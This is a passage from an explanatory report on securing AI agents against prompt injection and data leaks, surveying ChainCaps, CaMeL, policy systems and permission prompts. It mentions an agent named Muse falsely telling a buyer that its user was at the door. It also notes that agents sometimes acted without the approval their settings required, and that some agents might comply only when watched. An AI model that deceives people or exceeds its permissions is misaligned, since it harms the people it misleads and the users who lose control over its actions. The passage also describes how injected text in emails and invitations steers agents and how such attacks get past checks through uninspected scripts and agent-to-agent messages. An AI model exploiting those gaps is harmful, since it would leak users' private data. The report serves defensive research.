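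For the calendar agent this produces two requirements. Notices must contain only essential details of the event, without private reasons unless the user authorizes them. The agent must also tell everyone else promptly when it changes an event. A model can interpret these requirements well or badly, so the researchers turn them into rules that software can check:

- **Data:** Details of an event are private to people who aren't attending it. Anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient may not see.
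- **Order:** Directly after changing an event, the agent must send one email to each attendee.

The data rule lets a colleague see the details of the meeting, which he is attending, but not those of the medical appointment, which he isn't. Because the rule depends on who is attending, it works without recognizing medical terms. A filter that looked for sensitive words would have to understand the appointment's title, and might miss an abbreviation.

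Software outside the model then handles each step in one of four ways. It blocks private data from entering an email, requires notices after a change, allows the first notice to each attendee without asking, and asks the user before including something private.

Rules that each make sense can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could forbid the agent to send email once it has listed the calendar's events. But the agent presumably has to list events to find a conflict, so it could then never send the notices that the order rule requires. The data rule, applied strictly, would also block the new meeting time, because the agent chose three o'clock because of the appointment, and the time therefore derives partly from private information. A useful system needs an approved exception for it.

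The researchers checked their design with Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for counterexamples. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences of steps in which private data reached an outside email, but it found none once the rules were added. The rules still allowed harmless sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and telling the participants. Alloy checked every sequence up to a fixed length, but only in the model. The researchers hadn't yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's tool calls.

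The check also took the labels on data as given. MCP lets developers describe how their tools behave but doesn't require them to. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to declare what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether anyone has verified its output.

### Labels that follow the data

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, built and tested a system that tracks such labels. ChainCaps sits between an agent and its MCP servers and works without changes to either. It gives every piece of data a budget, which is the set of places the data may still go. When a tool combines several pieces, the result gets only the destinations they all share, and the tool's developer can set a further limit:

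budget of the result = tool's limit ∩ budget of input 1 ∩ budget of input 2 ∩ …

Suppose Ruth asks her agent for a one-page summary of payroll costs, laid out with a public template from the web.

| | Ruth's screen | Finance folder | Team's chat channel | Outside email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll file | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Public template | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarizing tool's limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
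| Finished summary | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The summary may go only to Ruth's screen and the finance folder, because no other destination appears in all three sets. If the agent tries to post it in the channel, ChainCaps blocks the post. Translating the summary, shortening it or pasting it into a new file can keep or remove destinations but can't add them. Jiang and colleagues prove that no chain of tools can give data a destination that one of its sources lacked, unless someone approves an exception. Each approval is a signed token that works once, for one particular request.

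ChainCaps has no access to the model's internals, so it can't determine which parts of the context influenced a sentence. Instead, it gives the whole context a budget, which everything the model writes inherits. Rewording a salary figure therefore doesn't remove its limits. But once the model has read the payroll file, it can't post anything in the channel, not even the time of Thursday's meeting. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but harmless tasks. Resetting the context's budget between tasks reduced this to 20%.

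ChainCaps did better in its main test, in which the researchers ran five models on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks, three times each. Attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs without ChainCaps and in 0% to 4.8% with it, while the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks. The attacks that succeeded despite ChainCaps mostly used something it couldn't observe, such as a script that the agent wrote and ran later. This gap could be large in practice, since the agents in Yang and colleagues' office tests did most of their work by running programs.

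Someone also has to write each tool's manifest, the file that states where its data comes from and what the tool can do. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and no ordinary work when experts wrote the manifests. When people wrote them by following a checklist, it blocked 91% of the attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27%, and the agents completed only half of their ordinary tasks. A firm therefore can't assume that careless manifests will only make the system too strict.

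### Keeping outside text away from the planner

With ChainCaps, the model still reads the supplier's text and may change its plan because of it. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps that text away from the model that makes the plan. It develops an earlier proposal by Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. For Ruth's request it would work roughly like this:

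1. A planning model reads Ruth's request and the descriptions of her tools, but none of her mail or files. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's latest message, extracts the prices, puts them in the budget, looks up the meeting and posts a summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the prices, the interpreter gives the price list to a second model. This quarantined model has no tools and can only return a value.
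4. The interpreter stores the value with a record of where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, it can compare these records with a security policy.

The CaMeL paper calls the records capabilities, but they are labels on data rather than the permission-carrying references that Hardy proposed. A hidden instruction in the price list could make the quarantined model return a wrong price, but it couldn't add a step to the program that sends an email.

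The drawback of this protection is that the planning model can't see what the tools return. It needs an exact description of each tool's output format in advance, and many tools don't come with one. It would also struggle with a request to do whatever the supplier's email asks, because it can't read the email.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well CaMeL works when several agents share a job. They adapted a standard set of tests so that a coordinating agent gave parts of each task to specialist agents, and ran 949 attacked tasks with each model. They compared systems without CaMeL, systems with CaMeL inside each agent, and systems that also used the researchers' extension, which protects messages between agents.

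| Model | Attacks succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With protected messages as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL did so at the boundary between agents. In Ruth's case, a coordinating agent might copy text from the supplier's mail into a request to the agent that handles chat. The coordinator's planner never sees the text. But the chat agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner sees the supplier's text and can take it as instructions. The system fails even though every agent runs CaMeL correctly, much as McCullough's secure components could form an insecure system when combined.

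Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any system with at least two agents and one untrusted source has this weakness if its agents can use ordinary messages to pass on what they read. An attacker who targeted this boundary would probably succeed more often than the table suggests. The paper's extension splits each message into an instruction, which must not depend on anything a tool returned, and data, which the receiving planner can't read.

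CaMeL also prevents some useful work. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it reduced the share that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Protecting the messages reduced the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Stronger models seem to be better at writing a program for data they haven't seen, so these losses may continue to shrink.

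These tests left out the last step's policy checks, which Ruth's salary rule needs. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on the checks halves the share of tasks CaMeL completes in a set of banking tests. They also found gaps in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program starts with a public note that says "rich" and changes it only if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL labels the note as secret if the program changes it. If the balance is high, the note stays unchanged and public, so anyone who reads it can learn that the balance is high.

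Garby and colleagues offer a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They prove a form of noninterference for every program in it, including agents that write and run their own code, and a computer has checked the proofs. Their agent completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. *CaMeLoT*, another successor, adds temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events, such as the one for the calendar agent.

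### Policies for a whole chain of tools

A firm could instead reject a dangerous combination of tools before the agent starts. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Microsoft. Each tool has a policy that states, among other things, how sensitive its data may be, whether it sends data outside the firm and which networks it may use. The system combines the policies of all the tools in a session and keeps the strictest value for each setting.

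The limits on all the tools should be combined at once. If one tool may use only networks A and B, another only B and C, and a third only A and C, any two have a network in common, but all three don't. Someone who approved the tools in pairs would miss the conflict.

The researchers wrote 16 policies for 32 common tools and counted how many combinations their software would block.

| Mode | Pairs of policies blocked | Groups of three blocked |
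|---|---|---|
| Every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the chain | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Tools without that clearance may take part, but sensitive data must stay inside | 42.5% | 60.5% |

No permitted pair could include the email policy in either mode. Reading documents also conflicts with posting to Slack, so the software would refuse Ruth's request at the start, even if the post contained only the time of a meeting. She could split the work into two sessions, but she would have to carry the prices from one to the other herself, or the label would have to stay attached to them.

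The percentages don't show how much work a firm would lose, because the firm may never want most of these combinations. They also depend on how sensitive the researchers judged each tool to be. Schneider and colleagues didn't test live agents, but they worked through some scenarios for the other half of their system, which watches what an agent actually reads. In one, an agent reads public documents, looks up employees' salaries, and then tries to upload a file to an outside service. The software blocks the upload and ends the session.

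Schneider and colleagues defend this strictness on the grounds that someone will notice a wrongly blocked task and can correct the policy, but nobody can take back leaked data. This argument is good for a single decision but weaker for a whole system, because employees who meet constant refusals may move their work to a tool that checks nothing. In 2022, Microsoft temporarily withdrew its block on Office macros after users complained.

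### Where to put the check

The software that enforces a rule can sit in several places between the model and the service it uses. Surapani and colleagues compare six.

| Place | What a check there can use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The tool's name and the details of the call | Calls that reach the tool by another route |
| In the software that runs the agent | The task, earlier steps and messages to other agents | Anything that happens outside that software |
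| In a wrapper around one tool | The exact details of the call, such as the recipient | Side effects hidden inside the tool |
| At the tool's server or gateway | The credential and the item requested | The user's task, and whose text led to the call |
| In the operating system | Files, programs and network connections | What the action is for |
| In the service that holds the data | Every request that reaches it | Usually everyone except the holder of the credential |

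They illustrate the difference with an assistant asked to summarize the user's meetings for the week. Text in one invitation is meant to make the assistant send the user's salary details to an outside address. A wrapper around the email tool can detect that the recipient is outside the firm, but can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A gateway at the mail service receives a valid credential, and has to allow all outside mail or none. The software that runs the agent can trace the request to the invitation and refuse it. But if another agent sends the email by a different route, only the mail service is certain to receive the call.

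Checks near the model can use more information about the task, while checks near the data are harder to bypass. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several checks together, which means a firm has to keep several sets of rules consistent. They report no common standard for where the checks should go.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why reviewing tools before installation can fail as a substitute for checking each call. Suppose two email skills have identical code, but the description of one tells the model to fill in a fixed template, while the description of the other leads it to include a password. A reviewer who examines only the code can't tell them apart. Software can examine the actual message just before it is sent and compare it with the user's request.

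PACE makes its check at that moment. Across eight sets of tests, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by at most three percentage points. But the version tested could restore a call that one part of the system had proposed to block. PACE's full guarantee applies only to a version that can't do this, so it doesn't cover the version that produced these results.

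### Approval fatigue

When no rule settles a case, the software can ask the user. People quickly get tired of being asked. If an agent asks a user for approval 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful one about every 25 working days, after approving roughly 1,000 others.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Many of the proposals asked little of the user, stated their rules formally, or enforced them without relying on a model's judgement, but none did all three. The commercial agents mostly either asked the user for permission very often or let a model decide, with little explanation.

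The user's settings didn't always have the effect they appeared to have. Claude's chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. The researchers found no permission settings for ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked through a remote browser. It opened Gmail without approval, although ChatGPT needed approval to do so in an ordinary chat. However, the commercial agents usually let people change permissions later, which only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed.

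Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt should show the action, the recipient, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. It should also let the user narrow the action, not just accept or refuse it. Ruth would learn little from a prompt to approve the agent's post in the team's channel. She would probably stop if the prompt also showed that the post draws on the salary sheet and that an outside contractor reads the channel. The software needs the same labels that ChainCaps and CaMeL use to write that prompt, so better labels would also make the remaining prompts more useful.

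### Harmful choices that the rules permit

An agent can do damage without breaking any rule about where data goes. Suppose Ruth's firm allows prices from the supplier's list to enter the budget. The supplier's text could still lead a quarantined model to return the wrong price, and the transfer would look like a correct one. If the planner's program handles urgent orders differently, the supplier can also make an order look urgent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a failure of CaMeL, because the program already contained both branches.

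Harm can also build up over many permitted steps. A contractor might ask the agent a series of questions, each with a harmless answer, and combine the answers to work out the firm's negotiating position. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in their review that limits how much information an agent may use or reveal over a whole task.

Narrower rules could prevent some of these cases. For instance, the firm could require a person to confirm any price change of more than a fifth. Wei and Xiong's grants, which list permitted effects, could similarly restrict amounts and recipients. But when Muse falsely told a buyer that its user was waiting at the door, it sent the message to a permitted recipient through a permitted channel. To prevent that, the agent has to care whether what it writes is true, or someone has to read the message first.

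### Enforcement outside the model or better training

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on the model to enforce these limits. Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that it follows its operator before its user and its user before a web page. Surapani and colleagues accept that such training helps, but object that it still relies on the model to enforce its own limits. A failure rate of a few percent may be tolerable in a writing assistant but not for payments, because an attacker can keep trying. Garby and colleagues likewise object to filters that look for malicious text, because each new filter prompts attackers to look for a new way around it.

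The best evidence for training as a defence comes from the results without CaMeL. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1 but in none with the much newer GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 had no defence outside the model. It also completed more of the ordinary tasks, so it wasn't avoiding attacks by doing less. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may have been, since few attacks on it succeeded but it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks.

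Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result doesn't show that it is immune. The attacks in their test were fixed, and they cite a large trial with adaptive attackers in which every leading model failed at least sometimes. Even for the fixed attacks, no successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, someone who sent 200 malicious emails would have a 55% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent.

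Better models could help where enforcement is weak. Enforcement's guarantees depend on labels that people often get wrong, and a careful model might detect that a file marked as public contains salaries. No data rule would have stopped Muse's false message, but a more honest model might not have sent it. In some tests, such as Dingeto and Leeney's, models are already good at staying within explicit limits.

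The two approaches also depend on each other. CaMeL interferes less with the work of stronger models, and enforcement is safer when the model isn't looking for a way around it. Surapani and colleagues note that authorization researchers generally assume that an agent will accept its limits, while safety researchers also study agents that might comply only when someone is watching. Such an agent could learn to use the scripts that ChainCaps can't inspect.

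The best way to enforce a limit therefore depends largely on whether a firm can state the harm in advance. Ruth's firm can say that salary data must never reach an outsider, and a leak can't be undone. For a rule like that, a check the model can't override is much better than relying on the model, even if the model very rarely fails. But the firm can't list everything that would make a message to a supplier unwise, so for those messages it has to rely on the model's training or on someone reading them.

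### Which suite repairs have a counterpart

Several of these defences repeat repairs that Microsoft and Google made to their suites, with some important changes.

| Repair in a suite | Counterpart for agents | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Protected View shows a file but disables its active parts | CaMeL's quarantined model reads text but has no tools | The user can't leave the protected state with one click |
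| Office blocks macros in files from the internet | CaMeL stops outside text from adding steps to the plan | CaMeL doesn't need to find the instructions first |
| The Mark of the Web records that a file came from outside | ChainCaps and CaMeL label individual pieces of data | The labels pass to anything derived from the data |
| Outlook asks before another program sends mail | The agent's software asks before a tool call | The software may know which text led to the request |
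| Google revoked a malicious application's access | Schneider and colleagues' software ends a session | It acts automatically, before the forbidden transfer |

Signed macros have no good equivalent for AI agents. A signature on a supplier's email could prove who sent it, much as a macro's signature identifies its publisher. But Ruth trusts her supplier to state his prices and doesn't trust him to choose who receives her files, and the same email may contain both prices and instructions about where to send files.

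Judging by the products Michael and Roesner tried, agent makers' most widely adopted fix by the middle of 2026 was a prompt asking the user for approval. Attackers, however, had spent two decades persuading Office users to click through prompts about macros.
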